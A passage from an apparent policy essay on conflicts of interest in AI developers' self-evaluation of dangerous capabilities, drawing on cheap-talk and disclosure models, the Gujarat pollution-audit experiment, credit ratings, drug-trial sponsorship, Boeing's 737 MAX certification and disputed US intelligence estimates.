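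If missing a dangerous ability is nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability that a model has the ability is above 10%. An unbiased evaluator who puts that probability at 15% should then say that the ability can't be ruled out. If the evaluator says this of twenty such models, about seventeen will turn out to lack the ability. That would look like a long run of false alarms, even though the estimate was correct every time.

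A developer whose testers put the probability at 90% could use the same phrase. It would be true, but it would sound much milder than admitting that the model had probably crossed the threshold. Using it can also spare the developer the slow tests that would settle the question. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is compatible with either number. Readers would need the probability itself, and enough similar announcements to compare the probabilities with later test results. Inconsistent standards would be stronger evidence of bias than the phrase. A developer that adds safeguards at 15% when they are cheap, but demands near-proof when they would delay a release, is letting the commercial cost influence what it calls a technical finding.

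### Advice that nobody can check

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, offers some precise answers about how much an interested adviser can convey. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both.

Let t be how safe a model is, from 0 (extremely dangerous) to 1 (harmless), with every value equally likely. The developer knows t and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses a, the amount of freedom the developer gets in releasing the model. Their losses are

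regulator's loss = (a − t)²

developer's loss = (a − t − b)²

The regulator wants the developer's freedom to match the AI system's safety exactly, but the developer wants slightly more freedom, by an amount b. The developer can send any message without penalty, and the regulator can't verify it, a situation economists call cheap talk.

An exact and honest report is impossible here. If the regulator believed every number, a developer with t = 0.60 and b = 0.05 would claim 0.65. If the regulator responded by subtracting 0.05, the developer would add 0.10. The developer can still report a broad category honestly, because exaggerating would mean claiming the next category up, which would bring more freedom than even the developer wants.

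Suppose two neighbouring categories have widths w1 and w2 and meet at t. The regulator, knowing only the category, chooses its midpoint, which is t − w1/2 for the lower one and t + w2/2 for the upper. A developer exactly at the boundary must find both equally good, so its ideal action, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (w2 − w1)/4, so w2 = w1 + 4b

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the widths of N categories add up to

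Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, the developer can convey at most N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Dean (2017) derives the same limit in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, with the shift on the receiver's side, so the categories shrink instead of growing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's original proof that such equilibria exist (in an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour), but they supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

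With b = 0.05, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, and four give 1.2, which is above it. The developer can therefore convey at most three messages. The lowest category has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13. The labels are arbitrary.

| Message | Range of t | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Doubtful" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

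Without any advice, the regulator would choose 0.5 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.083. These three vague messages cut that error by about 80%, to 0.016. With b = 0.25, even two messages are too many, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 1 and the result must be less than 1. That leaves only one possible message, so the regulator learns nothing.

A developer with a reason to understate danger tells readers more when it admits to a problem than when it denies one, because "safe" covers more than half of all possible models, while "dangerous" covers about an eighth. If the developer has a reason to overstate danger, its reassurances are more precise than its warnings.

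The regulator in this model knows the developer's incentive and allows for it, so its choices are right on average within each category. Dependence makes what the regulator learns less precise but doesn't bias its conclusions. A tie is therefore less harmful when readers know about it and understand it.

Crawford and Sobel show that the receiver does better, on average, as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided that they settle on the most informative equilibrium. But Dean notes that there is always another equilibrium they could settle on, called babbling, in which the sender picks messages at random and the receiver ignores them. A regulator that dismisses everything developers say could bring this about, because the developers would then have no reason to choose their words carefully. Dean adds that the messages could just as well be the names of football teams. Likewise,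 a reader can learn from ratings such as High and Critical only as much as the developer's pattern of using them allows.

Several of the model's assumptions fail for real developers. Most seriously, readers don't know b. Because the incentives run in both directions, readers may not even know whether b is positive or negative, and a reader who guesses wrong will correct the report in the wrong direction. Developers don't know the true danger either, as the scatter in their test results shows. Lying can also hurt a developer, because employees can talk to journalists and investors can sue. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this case, which falls between advice that senders can falsify freely and evidence that they can't falsify at all.

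### Evidence that a developer can withhold

Suppose instead that a developer can keep a test result secret but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, which concluded, much more hopefully, that the developer will disclose everything.

Suppose safety scores range from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and the reader knows that the developer has run the test. If every developer kept quiet, the reader would assume the average, 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they had, silence would mean a score between 0 and 50, and the reader would assume 25. Everyone above 25 would then publish, which would lower the assumption to 12.5, and so on. In the end only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers are right to treat silence as a score of 0.

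If readers know that a developer ran a test and could easily have published the result, they should assume that an unpublished result is bad. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), readers can apply this rule if they think strategically and know both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants. Such readers may be able to get all the relevant information from that party alone, without hearing from an opponent.

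Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why company managers withhold information whose release wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. In one, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information to release. Similarly, an AI developer that ran no test can't prove that it ran none, so a developer with a bad result can keep quiet and hope readers assume it has no result.

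The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the developer has a result, and put the results on a scale from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The developer hides anything below some cut-off x. At the cut-off it gains nothing either way, so x must equal the reader's estimate after silence:

x = [(1 − q) × ½ + qx × x/2] / [(1 − q) + qx]

The solution is

x = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

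If the reader is 75% sure that the developer ran the test, x is one third, so the developer hides the worst third of its results. In half of the cases where a developer reports nothing, it is hiding a result. If the reader is 96% sure, x is still one sixth. A small doubt about whether a test took place therefore lets developers hide a lot of bad results. It also hurts developers who ran no test, because readers rate their models below average.

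Publishing a list of every test run, including those with secret results, removes this protection. The list only has to show that a result exists, without details of how to attack anything, and readers can then draw their own conclusion if the developer withholds the result. That conclusion is weaker when the developer could have an innocent reason to keep even a good result secret. Some capability results could help rivals, which makes them what accountants call proprietary information, meaning information whose release can affect a firm's future earnings. Dye's theories leave out this kind of information. Other results could help attackers. Developers can deal with some of these cases by showing the result to a trusted outsider who publishes a statement, as the STREAM standard suggests.

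Readers also have to be suspicious enough of missing results, and often they aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the disclosure game. Senders published favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards get hardly any feedback, since they seldom learn what a missing result was, so a developer that expects them to be too trusting about missing results is probably right.

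Full disclosure doesn't prevent bias if the developer chooses what to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) analyses an adviser who decides how closely to study a question before reporting on it. If a less detailed study is always possible and always cheaper, the adviser reports everything it learns, because it has no reason to pay for information it would only withhold. The bias then comes from its choice of how closely to study the question. An inspector with access to all of such a developer's files would find nothing hidden, even if the developer had tested an ability with only one simple prompt or never commissioned an expensive human study. To find this kind of bias, an inspector has to ask what a curious evaluator would have tested, and preferably has the money and access to test it.

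### Setting advocates against each other

Courts have long dealt with one-sided research by paying someone to look for the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave this practice an economic justification, which Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) set out and extend in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision-maker hires people to look for arguments for and against a change. It can't verify how hard they search or prove what they found, so it can only reward them according to its final decision. That works badly when a single investigator has to look for both kinds of argument, because opposing findings cancel out and leave the investigator no better off than if they had found nothing.

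Suppose each search costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. A single investigator gets a bonus only if the decision moves away from the default, which happens when exactly one search succeeds. One search gives a 40% chance of the bonus, and two give 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $1.25 million to cover its $100,000 cost. At that level, the average payment is $600,000 for work that costs $200,000. If each search had a 50% or higher chance of success, no bonus would be large enough to make the second search worthwhile.

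With two advocates, each gets a bonus when the decision goes its way, which happens only if it finds something and the other finds nothing. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A bonus of about $417,000 is enough to make each advocate search, so the average payment is $100,000 each. The decision-maker gets the same two searches for a third of the money, although neither advocate is trying to be impartial.

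For a model release, the developer would argue the model is safe to sell, and somebody else would gain by showing that it isn't. A reader could then tolerate bias in the developer's report, since it would be only half the evidence. American intelligence officials tried something similar in 1976, when they let an outside panel called Team B challenge the official estimate of Soviet forces.

The arrangement requires opposed interests. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can help if the parties' interests conflict strongly enough. Two outside evaluators who both need the developer's goodwill don't have opposed interests, and two rival developers may not either if both would prefer lax rules.

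AI releases also usually lack the neutral judge that the theory assumes, because the developer both argues for the release and decides on it. The version that Beniers and colleagues study also assumes that advocates can't forge or hide evidence. In practice, an advocate paid to find danger could exaggerate weak evidence of it, and a developer could hide strong evidence, so somebody still has to check the tests.

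Beniers and colleagues argue that when two advocates search at the same time over a longer period, one may find strong evidence early and leave the other with little hope of winning. Keeping both at work then means paying them more than their effort costs. Letting one finish before the other starts reduces these extra payments, because the decision-maker can adjust the second advocate's reward to what the first one found. In many European governments, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for reasons to cut them. A developer could publish its safety case first and then give a paid opponent time to attack it. Searching in turn slows the decision or leaves less time for each search, and the opponent's turn would come just as the developer's staff had finished testing and wanted to release the model.

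## What happens in other industries when the tested party pays the tester?

The models of interested advice give the direction of a bias but not its size in practice. The most careful measurement comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the experiment chose and paid the private firms that audited them.

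### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

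The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. These follow-up measurements are called back-checks.
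- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The colleges used the same method at the same spot, and they could not compete for the audits because their certificates covered a different class of plant. Late in the second year they also measured a sample of control plants, without telling the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings for the same chimney or drain, one from a paid auditor and one from someone with no reason to favor the plant.

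At control plants, auditors reported that 7% of readings for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, were above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just under the limit, where a plant passes without its readings looking suspiciously low.

| Who hired the auditor | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Back-checks at 75–100% of the limit |
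|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers, with the other reforms | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at plants under the reforms than at the others, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms volunteering for the new scheme.

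The reformed plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the control plants about six months after the last audit visit. This result is less certain than the one about reporting, because a few very dirty control plants account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for gross violations. Plants seem to have changed their behaviour in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

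Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the back-checks. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor business despite the back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report.

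The experiment provides weaker evidence about two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants when the bonuses began, although other changes between the two years could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at control plants, apparently because they realised a check could happen there too. Anyone who proposes only central payment, or only random assignment, for another industry can't assume it would achieve the full 80% reduction in false reports.

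### Bond ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers who issued the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between these dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

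While only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That was worth 0.1 percentage points of interest to the borrower, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

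Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating or probably paid higher fees. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. But an agency correcting for that harshness would have had no reason to raise only those bonds' ratings.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for their credit ratings. It concluded that issuer-paid ratings give investors a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones. It also found that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too high. An investor choosing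 between two bonds may need only the ranking, but a rule that permits any bond above a certain grade depends on the grades themselves being accurate. A capability threshold for an AI model likewise depends on an accurate measure of the model's capability.

### Drug trials

Drug companies often pay for, and sometimes run, the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of 75 papers that compared these trials with others. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent trials favoured the drug they tested, about 76 of 100 sponsored trials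 would.

Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, though Cochrane rates that evidence as low quality. Their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies did, so someone who reads only the conclusion is more exposed to the sponsor's influence.

The usual checklists for judging a trial didn't detect the bias. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients at random or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). A company can run a technically excellent trial on a question whose answer it expects to favor its product. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes one way to do this, by comparing drugs at unequal doses. When one group of researchers looked at trials with unequal doses, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher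 dose.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, and found that a drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid. Comparing the same drugs accounts for the possibility that companies mostly fund trials of drugs that really are better. The trials' observable characteristics didn't explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished, explained an important part of it.

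This makes pre-registration promising, since a company can't easily hide a trial it has already announced. Oostrom concludes that it may overcome the bias. Decker and Ottaviani's *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023) also suggests that it matters. Among drug trials that weren't pre-registered, the number of results jumps at the 5% threshold for statistical significance, the conventional cutoff for counting a result as a finding. The jump resembles the cluster of pollution readings just under Gujarat's legal limit.

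Industry funding doesn't always inflate a study's data. In animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol, studies without industry money reported larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The industry studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), although a difference that size could be chance. The industry studies may have reported smaller benefits because companies need to know whether a drug works before spending a fortune on human trials. AI developers have a similar need when they test a model for their own planning, so their private estimates may be more accurate than the ones they publish.

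### Bias without dishonesty

Many Gujarat auditors must have known that they were inventing numbers. But an AI evaluator who uses weak prompts and stops testing early may be sincere, so it matters whether a conflict of interest can bias somebody who is trying to be fair.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, separated lying from sincere error by comparing people's public statements with their private estimates. People with a partisan tie leaned towards their side in both, even though they had a clear incentive to make their private estimates objective. If they had only been lying, the private estimates would not have leaned. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

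Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this. In 2002, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an earlier experiment in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged a company's ambiguous accounts. Those who had to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its books than those who imagined working for another firm that dealt with it. The auditors had no money or career at stake in the experiment. They face stronger pressure in real audits, though colleagues also review their work and they can lose their licences.

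In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, asking evaluators to promise impartiality would achieve little, since a biased evaluator can make the promise honestly. Penalties for deliberate falsehood would also miss much of the bias.

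### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The auditors and rating agencies at least worked for separate firms. The safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a closer match for in-house AI evaluation, because Boeing's own employees did much of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to examine some parts on its behalf. About 1,500 people belonged to Boeing's unit for this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it. The FAA had once appointed such engineers individually and dealt with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers.

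The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives published the fullest inquiry in September 2020. It found that Boeing had strong financial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. A Boeing employee whose job included representing the FAA agreed.

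The committee also found that Boeing had kept an important test result from the regulator. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

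Information also got lost inside the FAA. Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful during development, raising the most it could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

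Who employed the engineers was only part of the problem. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, which fitted the FAA's own guidance, so independent engineers following that guidance could have made the same mistake. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions, so working for the regulator didn't guarantee independence from the company.

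In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit, and unit members may speak directly to FAA staff. Company supervisors who interfere with the unit's work face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions behind a critical new feature before it lets the manufacturer certify that feature.

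Those changes address both the pressure and the missing information, but the employees remain on Boeing's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel that the act created reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. AI developers that try to protect their own evaluators will face the same difficulty.

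### Can reputation or liability keep a paid tester honest?

In principle, a tester caught being lenient loses the trust that makes its reports worth buying. Evidence from Gujarat gives this some support. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a 2013 paper by the same researchers (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues), found that some auditors performed well even in this corrupt market. They appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that good auditors use their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator's attention. So a reputation for accuracy can benefit a tester, but only if somebody with power over the client cares about it. A trusted tester could also protect a client that doesn't deserve it.

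The threat of punishment had much less effect there. Auditors could in theory lose their certificates for false reports, but the regulator considered the reports useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Boeing faced a far more credible threat. The MAX crashes cost it many billions of dollars, including a settlement of over $2.5 billion with the Justice Department in 2021, but the prospect of such losses had not prevented the failures. Decision-makers may think a disaster is unlikely, or expect to have left by the time it happens. Neither case proves that liability is useless, because there are no case studies of the disasters it prevents.

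Separating evaluators from the sales side can reduce bias even within one company. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The size of the difference predicted later downgrades. This suggests that an evaluator's bias doesn't depend only on who employs them.

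### What carries over to AI

The 29% rate of false reports in Gujarat, the fifth of a rating category and the ratio of 1.27 measure different things, and none of them is an estimate of how far AI developers understate danger. But the bias in these industries was strongest near a threshold, where the most money was at stake, and in choices that standard quality checks didn't cover, so anyone reviewing a developer's evaluations should be most suspicious of scores just below a capability threshold and of conclusions more reassuring than the data support.

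Developers also have more control over their tests than the Gujarat plants did. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what evaluators assess. The plants couldn't choose which pollutants counted or set the legal limit.

The Gujarat reforms would be hard to copy in full in AI testing. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign at random in the first year and 34 in the second, but few organisations can test a frontier AI model well. Duflo and colleagues also say that assignments should probably last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same would apply to evaluators learning a developer's internal systems, whether a common fund or the developer paid them.

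The most serious obstacle is the back-check. A college could return to the same chimney with standard equipment and compare its reading with a numerical legal limit. In AI testing, even one evaluator can get very different figures from the same runs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a back-check produced a higher score than the developer's, the developer could reply that the second team had given the model help that no attacker would have. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check would then reward evaluators for using the second team's methods, even if those methods were inaccurate.

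AI models also change quickly. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A college could compare its reading with the auditor's after ten days, but a second AI evaluation team arriving that late might be testing a different system. The developer would have to preserve the exact version, with its tools and safeguards, until the second team had finished.

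Some back-checks are still possible. An outsider could rerun a random fifth of a developer's automated tests, using the recorded settings and the preserved model. That would catch invented or miscounted results, the main problem in Gujarat, but it would not reveal that a test was too weak. To catch weak testing, a second team has to be free to try harder than the developer did. If it gets the model to carry out an attack that the developer reported it couldn't, others can confirm the result by repeating the demonstration. If the second team also fails, the model may lack the ability, or both teams may have missed the approach that works.

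## What do disputed intelligence estimates show about pressure on analysts?

Intelligence analysts often search for something without finding it, and then have to decide whether it is absent or well hidden. Their employers may have a stake in the answer. The United States has declassified several estimates on which its agencies disagreed, along with much of what it later learned, so readers can compare what each side wanted to be true with how wrong that side was.

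### What counts as politicisation

Politicisation is the shaping of an intelligence estimate by what policymakers or the analyst's own organisation want it to say. The CIA ombudsman who hears complaints about it defined it more narrowly, according to Slate, as "alteration of analytical judgments under pressure to reach a particular conclusion". Under that definition, an estimate is politicised only if an analyst changes a judgement because someone applied pressure.

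Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, recognises a broad sense in which politicising a question only means bringing it into politics. According to a review published by the CIA, there is nothing necessarily wrong with this. Betts's objection is to letting policy preferences decide what analysts conclude, and Pherson and Pherson quote his rule that such preferences "must never determine intelligence judgments". Rovner (2014), in *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, notes that some people see politicisation wherever intelligence and policy overlap, while others dismiss the problem because overlap is unavoidable. Neither view helps an investigator much. Analysts have to know what policymakers are deciding, so contact between them does not by itself prove that a judgment was politicised.

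Pressure on analysts is hardest to detect when no one gives an order. Moretti's *The Psychological Puzzle* describes policymakers who ask the same question repeatedly or keep requesting more detail. They may simply want to understand the answer, or they may be signaling that they dislike it, and some analysts then produce a friendlier one out of self-interest or resignation. The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested that analysts can also come to believe the convenient answer, like the participants in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Those analysts don't have to choose between pleasing a policymaker and meeting professional standards, and they have nothing to report to an ombudsman.

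### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Politicians compared such forecasts with American plans and warned of a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy made an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

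By then the agencies disagreed. Forecasts now counted launchers, because a missile without one had little military use. The table compares two forecasts for mid-1963 with the number of launchers the CIA later concluded had existed. The August 1960 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and the September 1961 figures come from its *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

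| Forecast for mid-1963 | Made in August 1960 | Made in September 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | About 250 |
| CIA director | 400 | 75–125 (agreed estimate) |
| Army and Navy | 200 | 75–125 (agreed estimate) |
| Later count | 91 | 91 |

The Air Force operated the country's bombers and long-range land-based missiles, so a large Soviet force was an argument for giving it a larger budget. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* finds that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy competed for the same money and had a reason to keep estimates of Soviet forces low, so their better forecast doesn't show that they were neutral. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cautions that the Air Force's motives are hard to establish, although its institutional benefit is clear. Its officers also had a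 theory that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and would build whatever that required, and they may well have believed it.

They could keep believing the theory because there was hardly any evidence about deployment. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet test range but only part of the rest of the country. Most of the agencies concluded that finding no missile bases didn't mean there were none. The Army objected in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, arguing that much of the evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

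The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites and had briefed the other agencies on its conclusions without sharing the underlying data. The CIA director ordered the agencies to cooperate, and a joint committee chaired by an Air Force colonel formally asked the Air Force for the data. A working group then reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated only four others possible and none probable. That summer, the Air Force still raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700.

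Satellite photographs and a spy in the Soviet defence ministry, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, settled the question in 1961. Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first missiles because they were too cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller design. That September the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, saying there had been about 50 in mid-1961, but the CIA later put the true number at four.

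Self-interest explains only part of this error. The Air Force's August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was 609 launchers too high. The CIA had no missiles of its own to pay for, yet its director's forecast was 309 too high, about half the Air Force's error. In the February 1960 estimate, the Air Force had forecast 185 launchers for mid-1961, within the other agencies' agreed range of 140 to 200. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the agencies had mostly agreed on the earliest forecasts and diverged only around the end of 1959. They had all assumed that a country able to build these missiles in large numbers would do so quickly.

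The missile gap also shows how an improvement in method can look like manipulation. Until January 1960, the published figures described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy. The defence secretary then told Congress that the new estimate described how many it probably would deploy. The new basis was better, but it gave a lower number, which suited an administration accused of neglecting the country's defences. Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the basis had changed. An AI developer that adopts a better test just before a release, and gets a more reassuring result, should expect the same suspicion.

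### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

Seven years later the military wanted a low estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam. American commanders there measured their progress partly by comparing their own strength with the enemy's. If the enemy was far stronger than they had thought, President Johnson would have to send more troops or withdraw, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*.

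Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, found captured enemy records that listed 11,000 members in a province where the official count was 1,400 communist fighters. In August 1966 he circulated a memorandum arguing that the national count could be too low by as many as 200,000, and he went on to write many more memoranda.

In September 1967 the CIA and the military command met to agree on an official estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam. According to Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, the CIA's side thought the total could be as high as 430,000, and the command would accept no more than 300,000. General William Westmoreland, who led the command, worried about how the American public would react to such a large increase. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the agency's own history of the affair, quotes a cable in which the CIA's negotiators concluded that Westmoreland had given an instruction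 "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total under 300,000.

Much of the argument was about whether to count the enemy's part-time village militias, which laid mines and booby traps but seldom fought as units. The command said they weren't really soldiers, and it had a reasonable case. The CIA's director accepted a compromise, and the estimate published that November left the militias out of the total. Changing the definition could lower the total without falsifying a headcount. An AI developer could do something similar by deciding that a dangerous task doesn't count if a human expert had to correct the model once.

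Adams wasn't the only person producing higher figures. In a memorandum that the CIA later released, he cited an unpublished study by the command itself that put the irregular forces at 198,000, which was 13,000 more than in the command's draft of September 1967. His own estimate for 1966 was between 250,000 and 300,000. The CIA later replied to his accusations by listing the hearings it had given him, including full briefings of its board of estimates and a seat on the team that went to Saigon. It said most of his colleagues had thought he needed to do considerably more research before anyone could decisively challenge the military's position. That may have been a fair view of his evidence at the time, but the military's lower figure stood in the meantime, and nobody seems to have asked for equally strong evidence for it.

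In January 1968 communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. Ford concludes that the CIA's estimates of enemy strength had been considerably more accurate than anyone else's, and that senior policymakers had overridden the agency's objections to the command's figures. Adams made his charges public in 1975. Westmoreland later sued a television network that had broadcast them, and the historian Moïse notes that the trial in 1984 and 1985 released a huge amount of information about wartime intelligence.

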